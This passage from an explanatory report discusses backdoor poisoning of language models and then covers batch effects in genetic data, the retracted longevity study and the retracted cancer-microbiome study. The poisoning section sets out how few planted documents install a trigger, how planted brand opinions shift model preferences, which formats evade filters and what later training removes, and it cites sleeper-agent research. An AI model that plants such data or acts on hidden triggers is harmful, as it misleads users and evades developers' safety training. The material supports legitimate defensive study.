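If the phrase is ordinary and occurs in 100,000 clean passages, 250 planted ones make up only about 0.25% of the passages containing it. In this case, the effect depends on the planted share, so if the clean data doubles, the attacker has to plant twice as many passages to keep up.

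If the phrase is a trigger that nobody else uses, c is zero and the fraction is 1. It stays at 1 when the clean data grow from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion, because the new text doesn't contain the trigger either. The limit on malicious noise that Kearns and Li proved doesn't cover backdoors, because it concerns the error on typical inputs. A model can be wrong every time the trigger appears and still be right on almost everything that ordinary users type.

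The fraction describes the best fit to the data, which training may not reach. It is also 1 for a single planted document, yet 100 documents failed to produce the new behaviour. Each batch moves the weights only a little, so the model needs a certain number of updates towards the behaviour before it appears. That fits the finding that fewer examples were needed when the learning rate was higher, and more when several examples shared a training step. It would also explain why the requirement is a count.

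Souly and colleagues instead suggest that two effects roughly offset each other. They expected the additional clean data to dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples. The clean text need not contradict the poison to dilute it. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about a billion tokens of other text between one planted document and the next, and each step on that text could undo a little of what the model had just learned. Later tests showed that clean training does weaken backdoors, though slowly.

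Some of their results help to separate the two explanations. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on half the usual amount of data, the usual amount and double that amount, and the attack worked about equally well each time. Faster learning in larger models cannot explain this, because the model's size did not change. The fine-tuning experiments also kept the model fixed while the ordinary data grew a hundredfold. Both results favour the lack of counterexamples as the explanation. But a fourfold increase in pretraining data is much smaller than the twentyfold difference between the smallest model and the largest, and the experiments did not vary model size while holding the data constant. Larger models may well need their faster learning to retain a backdoor over the longer gaps between poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues (2024) which found that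 larger models are more susceptible to poisoning.

### Planted opinions without a trigger

To change what a model tells everyone, an attacker has to plant text that affects answers to ordinary questions, not just to prompts containing a secret word. Clean text may contradict the planted text on those questions, so by the argument about counterexamples, the share of planted text should matter more than it does with a secret word.

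Besides estimating how comments reach a training set, Graf and colleagues tested how such comments affect a model trained on them. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair, all favouring the first company. One question asked which brand was better on rough roads, and its answer praised Citroën's stability. They repeated 40 of the 60 in the pretraining data until these made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They used the other 20 to test whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer as written or to the same answer with the company names swapped.

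Models trained on clean data preferred the first company 52% to 55% of the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, this rose to between 71% and 74% at every model size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3 percentage points for the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 11 points for the largest (1.3 billion).

Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share of planted text meant 20 times as much of it for the largest model as for the smallest. Larger models look easier to influence when planted text is measured as a share of the training data, but the pattern is different when it is measured in approximate numbers of tokens.

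| Planted tokens | Model size | Planted share | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points |
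| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points |

About 260,000 to 280,000 planted tokens moved the preference by about 10 points in two models, although their share of the training data was ten times higher in one model than in the other. With 2.6 to 2.8 million tokens, the preference moved by about 18 points in both. Beyond that, the effect levelled off. The amount of planted text therefore predicts the result better than its share does, even though the test questions contain no trigger.

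This doesn't refute the argument about counterexamples, but it shows that bad text can avoid them without a trigger. The argument depends on c, the number of clean passages that compete in the same context, and the web probably contains few direct answers to whether Citroën or Renault is better on rough roads. The near-even split in the clean models suggests that their training data didn't strongly favor either brand. Graf and colleagues did not try the much harder test of a claim that contradicts millions of web pages, such as a false capital for France. They also can't rule out the explanation based on faster learning, because their larger models had more clean data as well as more parameters.

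The planted text worked without a suspicious format. The main experiment formatted it as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Changing the labels to "Q" and "A", or removing them so that the text read like ordinary prose, produced almost the same shift before later training, 17 to 20 points at every size.

However, changing which of two sentences is more probable is a mild effect. It doesn't mean that a model would produce the claim unprompted or repeat it when challenged. The medical misinformation experiment that AIhub describes comes closer to real damage, since those models made more harmful errors, and on a subject where correct text is plentiful.

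### What later training removes

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, usually train it on human preferences, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. If this later training removes the effects of poisoned text, those effects never reach the public.

Most of the effect of planted opinions disappeared after Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and safety examples. When planted text made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens, fine-tuning reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, from 20.7 to 0.9 in the 709-million-parameter model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The models kept proportionally more of their shift when the share of planted text was lower. The largest model kept about a fifth of its shift, or 2.3 points, at 0.001%, compared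 with less than 15% at 0.1%. The test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so differences this small are uncertain.

The effect of the unlabelled text, which would be hardest to filter, also faded the most. In the largest model, it was −0.3 points after fine-tuning, effectively zero, compared with 2.2 points for the question-and-answer format. An attacker may therefore have to choose between avoiding detection and having a lasting effect.

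Backdoors wear off more slowly under ordinary pretraining. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the trigger worked less and less often, but the decline slowed over time. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the batches, though they could not establish why from three cases. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the German text as well. Clean training soon stopped this, which helps an attacker because a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

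Clean fine-tuning could weaken the attack further. When the researchers put all the planted examples at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Planted text scattered throughout training is less exposed to this effect because some of it always appears near the end.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster still. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models on questions in German with answers in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This is surprising under the counterexample argument, because the examples taught the models to answer in English, and the researchers did not need to know the trigger to write them. Evidently a model doesn't store each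 context separately, so training against a behaviour in one context can weaken it in others, including contexts the developer has never thought of.

Developers therefore have a better chance of removing backdoors that trigger behaviours they already train against, such as helping with harmful requests, than ones that trigger behaviours they haven't anticipated. But the test was simplified, using a harmless behaviour and only supervised examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also acquired its backdoor in fine-tuning, probably through changes to a small part of the network, which may have made it easier to remove. Souly and colleagues say they did not show a complete attack, from pretraining through realistic safety training to a finished product.

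Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results on whether later training removes planted behavior. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor that produced gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while the one that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived standard safety training more often in larger models, the reverse of what Graf and colleagues found for planted opinions. However, the backdoors in Hubinger's study were added through fine-tuning and depended on a trigger, whereas any ordinary conversation about cars or vaccines during later training can weaken a planted opinion.

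## How do laboratories and sequencing machines put errors into genetic data?

Genetic records can share a pattern of errors because the same laboratory processed them, not because someone designed the pattern, as with planted documents. These errors usually look like ordinary differences between people.

DNA is a long chain of chemical units, which geneticists write with the letters A, C, G and T. A person inherits about three billion letters from each parent, and nearly all of them are the same in everyone. A variant is a place where people differ, and the different versions found there are called alleles. In a table of genetic data, each row is a person and each column is a variant. Each entry is usually the number of copies of the rarer allele that the person has, which is 0, 1 or 2. A person with one copy of each allele is heterozygous at that variant.

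### From a sample to a row of numbers

The first step is to collect blood or saliva and extract the DNA. A technician can mix up two samples, and DNA from another person or from bacteria can get into the tube. Wickland, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of variant-level batch effects on identification of genetic risk factors*, describe the usual checks. They started with 10,993 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease and rejected samples with an estimated contamination of 2% or more, as well as samples whose DNA did not match the person's recorded sex or recorded type of a known risk gene. These and other checks removed about 10% of the samples.

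The laboratory then breaks the DNA into fragments and copies them. Many studies sequence only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. The laboratory isolates it with a capture kit, a set of short DNA strands that stick to the coding fragments. A kit may hold fragments with one allele more firmly than fragments with the other. Some people who carry both alleles then appear to have only one, because the laboratory washed away the fragments with the other.

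Next, a machine reads the DNA. A chip tests a fixed list of variants, often several hundred thousand, and gives off a fluorescent signal for each. Software sorts the signals into the three possible genotypes. If the chemistry for one variant is faulty, the chip can misread that variant in everyone.

A sequencer reads millions of short DNA fragments, so that several reads cover each position. The average number of reads per position is called the coverage. If only four reads cover a heterozygous position, there is a 12.5% chance that they all come from the same parent's copy and miss the other allele. With 20 reads, the chance is about two in a million. Laboratories that sequence at different coverage therefore make this error at different rates.

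Alignment software then compares each read with a reference genome, a standard human sequence, to find where the read belongs. Some stretches of DNA occur in several places, and the software may assign a read to the wrong place. Small differences between the two places look like variants.

Finally, a variant-calling program assigns each person a genotype. If 10 of 20 reads show a G and the rest an A, the person is almost certainly heterozygous. If only three show a G, the G could be an error or a real allele that the kit captured badly. Two programs, or two versions of the same program, may assign different genotypes to the same person.

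### Errors that travel together

If every sample goes through the same steps, many of these errors affect patients and healthy people alike and do little harm to a comparison between them. But large studies usually pool samples from several laboratories. The 1000 Genomes Project, a widely used public collection, took seven years and involved ten sequencing centres and five technologies (Mafessoni, Prasad and colleagues, 2018, *Turning Vice into Virtue*). Even within one laboratory, runs done at different times can differ. A processing date or a laboratory's name often serves as a proxy for causes nobody recorded, such as a change of reagents.

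Mafessoni and colleagues found a way to detect these errors without knowing who processed which sample. Variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, but variants on different chromosomes should be almost independent. If people with a rare allele on chromosome 3 also tend to have a particular rare allele on chromosome 11, a likely explanation is that one laboratory introduced both by mistake.

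The researchers measured the association between two alleles, A and B, as

D = Σ/n − 2p(A)p(B),

where n is the number of people and p is the frequency of each allele. Σ estimates how many inherited copies of the genome contain both alleles. Someone who is heterozygous for both variants adds only a half to Σ, because the data do not show whether both alleles came from the same parent.

Suppose 100 people include 20 from a faulty centre, which wrongly reports all 20 as heterozygous for two variants. Each false allele then has a frequency of 20/200, or 0.1. Σ is 10, so D is 10/100 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.08. If the same number of errors had been spread at random across all 100 people, about four people would have had both errors, Σ would have been about 2 and D would have been about zero.

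The researchers applied this test to 1,117 people from 12 populations in the 1000 Genomes data. They tested each population separately, because mixing people of different ancestry can also create such associations. They then added up each person's contribution to the suspicious pairs. In coding regions, these totals varied over 100 times as much as they did after the researchers shuffled chromosomes between people at random.

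The sequencing centre was the best predictor of a person's total. Models that included it explained up to 96% of the variation, compared with about 15% for a model that used only the person's population. Part of this effect arises because the centres sequenced to different depths. The same pairs also appeared in several populations, in a pattern that did not follow ancestry.

To identify the errors, the researchers looked for alleles that occurred mainly in people with high totals. They found 16,951 suspect variants among the common variants, defined as those with a frequency above 5% in at least one population. About 696 of these were in coding regions, where they made up roughly 1% of common variants. Suspect variants were much rarer outside coding regions, but the paper's figure of less than 0.001% must be a mistake, because the roughly 16,000 found there would then imply more than 1.6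 billion common variants.

The researchers checked these predictions against 69 genomes from Complete Genomics, a company that used a different sequencing technology. In coding regions, 85% of ordinary variants with similar frequencies also appeared in those genomes, but only 15% of the suspect variants did. From this, the researchers estimated that about 84% of the suspect variants in coding regions were real errors, compared with only 33% outside them.

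The errors could easily mislead a medical model. About 72% of the suspect variants in coding regions would change a protein, compared with 48% of ordinary variants, so they look more likely to cause disease. The project's quality filters missed most of them. Those filters relied on a separate round of low-coverage sequencing and did not use the exome data, where most of the errors probably arose.

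A Dutch dataset showed how pooling makes such errors visible. Each of its two parts came from a different technology. Neither part alone had an excess of associations between chromosomes, but when the researchers merged them, they found 2,750 suspicious pairs. The separate parts may also have contained errors, since the method can't detect a mistake that affects everyone equally.

### Errors that pass between databases

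Researchers reuse public genetic data, so an error can spread beyond the laboratory that made it. Mafessoni and colleagues found 69 of their suspected errors in coding DNA in the Haplotype Reference Consortium's collection, which includes 1000 Genomes data. The consortium's filters had evidently removed most of the others. Another 32 appeared in the Dutch dataset, perhaps because some stretches of DNA are hard for any laboratory to read.

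Contamination can spread through public databases. If bacteria get into an animal sample, a laboratory may include some of their DNA in the animal's assembled genome and deposit the result in a public database, where the bacterial fragment is labeled as the animal's DNA. Anyone who later uses the database to identify unknown DNA may mistake the same bacterium for the animal.

The effect on a model trained on DNA sequences should depend on what it learns to predict. A model that classifies DNA by species would learn the wrong label for the fragment. A model that only predicts the next letter from the letters before it might suffer less, since bacterial DNA could form a separate context, as gibberish did for GPT-2 in Ru and colleagues' experiments. The analogy is imperfect because animal and bacterial DNA use the same four letters and have some similar genes, whereas random tokens look nothing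 like prose.

### Variants that only one kit detected

Wickland and colleagues studied the 9,904 exomes that passed their checks. One centre had used a capture kit from Illumina, and two others had used one from NimbleGen. When the researchers ran PCA on 16,187 common variants, the clusters matched ancestry rather than centre or kit, so by the usual standard the data had no serious batch effect.

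The researchers then tested each variant for an association with Alzheimer's disease, adjusting for sequencing centre. Outside and away from known risk genes, 29 new variants passed the significance threshold. All 29 were significant only because of data from the centre with the Illumina kit. When the researchers repeated PCA with only these variants, the samples separated clearly by kit. The first PCA had not shown this separation because most variants gave similar results with both kits, and the few that didn't had little influence on the main axes.

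Adjusting for the centre did not solve the problem either. It accounts for differences between centres in the share of patients, but it cannot restore an allele that a kit failed to capture.

Wickland and colleagues think the 29 associations are probably real and that the NimbleGen kit missed the alleles. In samples from that kit, far fewer reads than expected contained the rarer allele. They also argue that the Illumina frequencies are closer to those in ExAC, a public database of exomes. Their own figures for healthy people give mixed support to this, as four of the variants show.

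| Gene containing the variant | Frequency with Illumina kit | Frequency with NimbleGen kit | Frequency in ExAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CCNK* | 6.8% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| *LGALS9* | 5.6% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| *CEACAM1* | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| *SLITRK5* | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

ExAC lists a frequency for 28 of the 29 variants. The Illumina figure is closer to ExAC's for 15 of them and the NimbleGen figure for 13, so the comparison barely favours either kit.

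The types of change are another reason to doubt the 29 variants. In 21 of them, an A changes to a C or a T to a G, which is the same change read from opposite strands of the DNA. Real variants show a wider mix of changes. The suspected errors in the 1000 Genomes data also included unusually many transversions, the chemical class that includes these changes, and unusually many changes to C or G.

An error in the Illumina data could create a false association only if it affected patients more than healthy people at that centre, for example because the centre processed the two groups at different times. Wickland and colleagues did not establish whether this happened, and they recommend testing such variants in other data or in the laboratory. They also point out that many researchers discard any association that appears in only one batch, and so lose a real discovery if that batch has the better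 data.

### The centenarians and the faulty chip

In July 2010, researchers at Boston University led by Paola Sebastiani and Thomas Perls reported in *Science* that 150 genetic variants could identify people likely to live to about 100. They had run a genome-wide association study, which compares how often many variants occur in two groups. In a separate test group, their model distinguished centenarians from controls (people with no sign of exceptional longevity) with 77% accuracy.

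Illumina made all the chips, but the models differed. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that most of the centenarians' samples were run on a chip that tests 370,000 variants, and about 10% on another, the 610-Quad. The controls' samples had also been run on a mixture of chips, some of them in other laboratories.

Within a week, geneticists had identified a likely fault. Kári Stefánsson, the head of deCODE Genetics, knew that the 610-Quad chip misread two of the variants with the strongest links to longevity. According to Scientific American's *Significant faults in "longevity genes" study surface*, the chip always detected the rarer allele there and missed the common one. The researchers had used the chip on a larger share of centenarians than of controls, so the rarer allele seemed to be associated with long life.

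A small share of faulty readings is enough to create a false difference between groups. Suppose that an allele has a true frequency of 5% in both centenarians and controls, and that a chip reports two copies of it for everyone. If 10% of the centenarians and none of the controls are tested with that chip, the allele's apparent frequency among centenarians is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, nearly three times the frequency among controls.

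Someone who knows the true and apparent frequencies can also work out what share of people were tested with the faulty chip. Stefánsson estimated from the published results that it was about 8%. The paper had not given the figure, but the Boston researchers then said it was 10%, according to Genetic Future's *Serious flaws revealed in "longevity genes" study* (2010).

The geneticist Daniel MacArthur, who wrote that post, also noticed that the longevity study's strongest signals stood alone in a plot of the results along the chromosomes. A real association appears as a tower of points, with weaker signals from neighbouring variants around the strongest. Isolated signals are typical of misread variants.

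The genetic testing company 23andMe found more warning signs in *Uncertainty Surrounds Longevity GWAS* (2010). A typical variant among the 70 that the longevity study initially identified had no reading for 9% of centenarians but only 3% of controls. The study's lenient threshold would also have let through about 18 variants by chance alone.

The two strongest variants also failed a test for Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. If an allele has a frequency of q and people choose partners without regard to it, a fraction of about q² of people should have two copies. In the example above, an apparent frequency of 14.5% predicts that 2.1% of centenarians have two copies, but the faulty chip would make it appear that 10.2% do. A deviation as large as the one 23andMe found for the two variants would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁰ trials.

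23andMe also tested the model on its own customers. It calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen old person than to a randomly chosen control, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published value was 0.93. The company got 0.532 using 134 customers aged 95 or over and more than 50,000 controls, which was not significantly better than chance. Few of the 134 were centenarians, so a somewhat weaker result was likely, but the test had enough people to rule out anything near 0.93.

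The Boston researchers had confirmed their findings in a second group, but this added little support because that group's controls came from the same database as most of the first group's, and its centenarians' samples had been through the same kind of testing. In Science News' *Critics point to flaws in longevity study*, the statistician Nicholas Schork said that both sets of data might contain the same bad readings. He called the error an honest mistake and said the statistical analysis was otherwise very careful.

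The researchers retracted the paper in July 2011. Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011) quotes their notice, in which they blame technical errors in the 610 chip and inadequate quality control. They still believed their main findings held. *Science* had reviewed a corrected version and rejected it, partly because it lacked a reliable replication, but the journal stressed that there was no misconduct. Someone could have faked the same result by editing a few columns for a tenth of the centenarians, and the table alone might not have shown whether a person or a chip was responsible.

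*Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans* (Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues, 2012) presented the cleaned analysis in another journal. An independent laboratory had retested the model's top 28 variants by a different method, with 99.7% agreement. Only one variant, near the gene *APOE*, now reached genome-wide significance. Earlier studies had linked *APOE* to lifespan and Alzheimer's disease.

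A new model with 281 variants correctly classified 89% of the people whose data the researchers had used to build it. In an independent group, it recognised 60% of the very old and 58% of the controls, where guessing would get 50% of each. The researchers point out that it recognised 85% of those who lived past 105. Some of the signal may be real, but most of the accuracy that had attracted attention was gone.

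### Subtracting the batch

Retesting samples is expensive, so researchers often try to remove batch effects by calculation. ComBat, a widely used method, was designed for gene expression data, which record how active each gene is. For each gene, it estimates how far each batch's average and spread differ from the rest, then adjusts the values to remove those differences. Small batches give unreliable estimates, so ComBat moves each estimate towards what is typical for the other genes in that batch.

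Suppose a disease raises a gene's activity by 2 units, and a second laboratory's equipment adds 5 to every reading. Each laboratory tests equal numbers of patients and healthy people.

| | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 10 | 12 |
| Second laboratory | 15 | 17 |

The second laboratory's average is 5 units higher. Subtracting 5 from its readings makes the two rows identical and leaves the disease's effect of 2 intact.

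Correcting for known batches requires someone to have recorded them. Other methods infer hidden batches from the data, but this risks treating a biological difference as a technical one. Sprang, Andrade-Navarro and Fontaine (2022), in *Batch effect detection and correction in RNA-seq data*, tested an alternative on 12 public gene expression datasets. They used a program to score each sample's technical quality, then removed the differences that correlated with the score. By their own assessment, this worked about as well as using the recorded batches in 10 datasets, better in one and worse in one. In a quarter of the datasets, a standard method for inferring hidden batches distorted or erased the grouping of the biological samples.

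Quality scores have limits too. Only six of the 12 datasets showed a clear difference in quality between batches, and a laboratory can produce consistent errors in good-quality samples.

### When batch and disease coincide

Now suppose that the first laboratory tests only healthy people and the second only patients. The averages are 10 and 17. The gap of 7 combines the effects of the disease and the laboratory's equipment, and the data offer no way to separate them. The disease could account for 2 and the equipment for 5, or either could account for all 7. If ComBat removes the difference between batches, it also removes the disease's effect. Without the correction, the analyst attributes the whole gap to the disease.

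Partial overlap is less serious. If r is the correlation between batch and disease, adjusting for the batch multiplies the variance of the estimated disease effect by

1/(1 − r²).

With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and 95% of each group in its own laboratory, r is 0.9 and the factor is about 5.3, so an analyst would need roughly five times as many people to get the same precision as with a balanced design. At 100%, r is 1 and no number of people is enough. Spreading patients and healthy people evenly over the batches before the laboratory work starts avoids the problem. If it is too late for that, 23andMe suggests checking the important variants with a different technology, as the longevity researchers eventually did.

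A study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction has worked. *Identifying Crohn's disease signal from variome analysis* (Wang, Miller and colleagues, 2019) scored how badly each person's variants were likely to damage each gene. The researchers trained a model on the scores from one panel of 64 patients and 47 healthy people. When they combined this panel with three others and ran PCA, people clustered exactly by panel, so the model could not be used on the new panels as it stood.

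The researchers therefore applied ComBat to one new person at a time, without using that person's diagnosis, and retrained the model after each adjustment. One person's scores have no spread to estimate, so ComBat could adjust only the averages. In the largest test, the model gave a patient a higher score than a healthy person 76% of the time. But all 2,488 patients in that test came from one panel and all 544 healthy people from another, so any remaining difference between the panels could look like the disease.

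A second model's results suggest that such a difference did remain. This model used genes that earlier studies had linked to Crohn's disease, yet in the same test it ranked the patient higher only 30% of the time. Chance would give about 50%, and with so many people the result would rarely differ from that by more than a few points. Something other than the disease was probably making the two panels' scores differ, and it could also have improved the first model's result.

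Wang and colleagues also tested the first model on a smaller panel that contained both patients and healthy people. It ranked a patient above a healthy person 69% of the time, which is some evidence that it had learned about the disease. At its standard cutoff, it correctly identified 36 of 49 patients but only 5 of 13 healthy people. A larger test with patients and healthy people from the same laboratories would show how much of the 76% came from Crohn's disease.

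## When does a model learn where a sample came from instead of what it shows?

In the largest test of the Crohn's disease model, all the patients came from one panel and all the healthy people from another, so a model could have scored well just by recognising the panel. This can happen when a source leaves a detectable mark on its records, such as the image contrast of a particular scanner, and the mark is associated with the label in the training data. A mark that is equally common among sick and healthy people doesn't help a model predict who is sick.

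A model can learn to predict the label from the mark even when every label is correct and every image is faithful.

### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Suppose two hospitals each supply chest X-rays from 1,000 patients. The first specialises in lung disease, and 900 of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 100 at the second. The first hospital's machine prints a small letter in the corner of every image. A rule based on the lungs is right 85% of the time for both sick and healthy patients at each hospital. Another rule uses only the letter, labelling patients "sick" if it is present and "healthy" if it is absent. This rule is right for 900 patients at each hospital, or 90% of the total.

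Developers usually test a model on records that they set aside at random. If they set aside a fifth of these X-rays, the test set would have 400 images from the same two hospitals in about the same proportions, so the letter rule would again score about 90% and the lung rule about 85%. These scores would hold for new X-rays from the same two hospitals, and a larger test set would only make them more precise. At a third hospital that prints no letters, however, the letter rule would label everyone "healthy". If half the patients there had pneumonia, its score would fall to 50%, while the lung rule would still score 85%.

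With only these two clues, a model that combines them can't predict more accurately than one that uses the hospital alone. At the first hospital, the odds that a patient has pneumonia are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at the lungs. Healthy-looking lungs divide those odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which still leaves odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. By the same calculation, a patient at the second hospital is more likely to be healthy even when the lungs look diseased.

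Scoring the model on each hospital separately would expose the letter rule, because the rule gives every patient at a hospital the same answer. But this works only for recorded sources, and a hospital can contain smaller sources, such as a portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients.

### Microbes in 33 types of cancer

A widely cited study of microbial DNA in cancer had this problem. It used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of sequencing data from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. TCGA was created mainly to study human genes, but sequencing a tumour also picks up DNA from any microbes in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched 18,116 TCGA samples from 33 types of cancer for microbial DNA. They reported distinct microbial signatures for most major types, in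 both blood and tumours. They also used microbial DNA in blood plasma to distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma, and suggested that the method might lead to a diagnostic test.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) report in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* that most of the study's classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate. They became suspicious because many classifiers relied on microbes that nobody had reported in humans, including some from the ocean and extreme environments. They reanalysed the data and found two serious faults.

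### Human DNA under bacterial names

Poore and colleagues started with the reads that TCGA's software had failed to match to the human genome. The program Kraken compared these reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes, looking for exact matches at least 31 letters long, and counted how many reads belonged to each genus (a group of related species).

Many of the leftover reads were human. Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from 683 bladder cancer samples with a more complete human genome, and 19.5% matched, or about 1.4 million reads per sample. Kraken's database did not include the human genome, but some of its bacterial genomes contained stretches of mislabelled human DNA. A human read could therefore match only sequences labelled as microbial.

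The critics traced this error in one bladder tumour, sample s2707, by counting its *Streptococcus* reads against different databases.

| Database | Reads or read pairs assigned to *Streptococcus* |
|---|---|
| Original study's database | 327,985 |
| Complete microbial genomes and the human genome | 1 |
| All 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016 | 1,434,287 |
| The same 10,270 genomes and the human genome | 10,792 |

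Of the reads that matched the 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, 98.1% also matched human DNA. Across 156 bladder samples, the average *Streptococcus* count fell from 560,000 in the original study to 36 in the reanalysis.

Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the comparison to 4,550 samples. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They explain that a tiny amount of contamination can inflate counts this much because some human sequences occur many times in the human genome. If one such sequence gets into a bacterial genome, it can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from a single human sample.

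Inflated counts alone don't explain how classifiers could tell 32 cancers apart, because a count that human DNA inflated equally in every cancer would not help to distinguish them. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a blog post about the dispute, argues that human DNA is unlikely to differ enough between cancers to produce such strong signals. The inflation might still have varied with a sample's source, since TCGA matched samples to one of two versions of the human genome depending on when it processed them. But the critics found a more direct explanation in the next step of the analysis.

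### A signal made from zeros

Poore and colleagues knew that batch effects could mislead them, so they normalised the counts to remove technical differences and trained their classifiers on the normalised values. The normalisation gave many cancers a recognisable value even for microbes that nobody had detected.

For example, Hepandensovirus, a shrimp virus, was the most important feature in one of the classifiers for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. None of the 79 TCGA samples of this cancer contained any reads from the virus. Only one of the 17,625 samples in the normalised data did, and it had two reads. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 adrenal samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

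A classifier could therefore use the rule "adrenal cancer if the value is at most 3.078874655", even though every value but one in this column was originally zero. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which doesn't fit its own counts.) The rule finds 71 of the 79 adrenal samples (90%) and wrongly includes 77 of the other 17,546 (0.4%). Of the 148 samples it selects, 48% are adrenal cancers, compared with 0.45% of the whole collection.

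To test how well classifiers could perform using only such values, Gihawi and colleagues built a table of normalised values for 12,803 tumours and 66 genera, chosen so that every original count was zero. They then ran the original study's code on it. The classifiers correctly identified a median of 94% of the samples of each cancer and rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancers, they did at least as well as the published classifiers by one standard measure. Testing on samples set aside from the same table could not have revealed the fault, because those samples had gone through the same normalisation.

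A correction for technical differences can add information about cancer to the data. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a microbe's count is zero in every sample, and the correction wrongly subtracts 0.3 from one hospital's samples and 0.1 from another's. The microbe's values now identify the hospital. If the first hospital supplied only adrenal tumours, a value of -0.3 also identifies the cancer, even though the program had no information about which samples were cancerous.

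Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know exactly where the real normalisation went wrong. In a comment on Retraction Watch, Aaron Thomason reports that the study's code had marked 191 microbes for removal because they had too few reads, but that 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus, remained in the data. He suspects that these nearly empty columns distorted the program's estimates of how much the counts varied.

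### The defence and the retraction

In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original study, whose first author was also Sepich-Poore, under a shorter surname. They pointed out that the normalisation program never received the cancer type. According to an update to the blog post, it received the sample type instead, such as tumour, blood or normal tissue.

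This makes a false signal less likely but doesn't exclude one. The blog post describes a simulation with 200 samples in four batches and an invented disease that had no effect on the microbes. When the disease was unrelated to the batches, normalisation added no obvious signal. When it was more common in some batches than in others, the normalised samples clustered by disease. The simulation gave the program the disease labels, which Poore and colleagues had not done, so the risk of a false signal was greater in the simulation than in their study. But according to the update, sample type was also related to the hospitals and laboratories in TCGA.

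The defenders also trained separate classifiers on data from each of seven sequencing centres. Those trained on the original counts performed about as well as those trained on the normalised counts, and relied on similar microbes. Differences between the centres could not have helped a model trained on data from only one of them. The result suggests that the original counts also contained information about cancer type, although it doesn't explain why a column of zeros became informative.

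That information could still have come from the hospitals. Each sequencing centre received tumours from many hospitals, and a hospital may have sent mostly one kind of cancer. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, tested this by predicting the cancer type from the name of the place that supplied the tissue alone. Even within a single sequencing centre's data, the median AUC (the ranking measure 23andMe used on the longevity model) was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. High accuracy within one centre is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected the microbes of a particular cancer.

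The test doesn't show that the classifiers recognised the hospitals. Sepich-Poore observed that samples from each hospital still seemed to cluster by cancer type after a correction for hospital. The blogger found that the clusters in the original counts disappeared after using nearby normal tissue to correct for body site. The same correction had less effect on the critics' cleaned counts, perhaps because so few reads were left to correct or because some real signal remained.

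Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA contamination in only 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, about 1%. Removing the 145 affected genera made no significant difference to the classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers' accuracy didn't depend on the contaminated genera, but it doesn't show that the read counts were right, because many reads can match a single repeated sequence. They also objected that the critics had used a human genome that did not exist when the original study came out. That affects how much blame the researchers deserve, but not whether the microbes were there. Their own later work, with stricter filtering, had reduced the microbial share of all TCGA reads from 2.5% to 0.08%.

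*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the response, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All authors agreed to the retraction.

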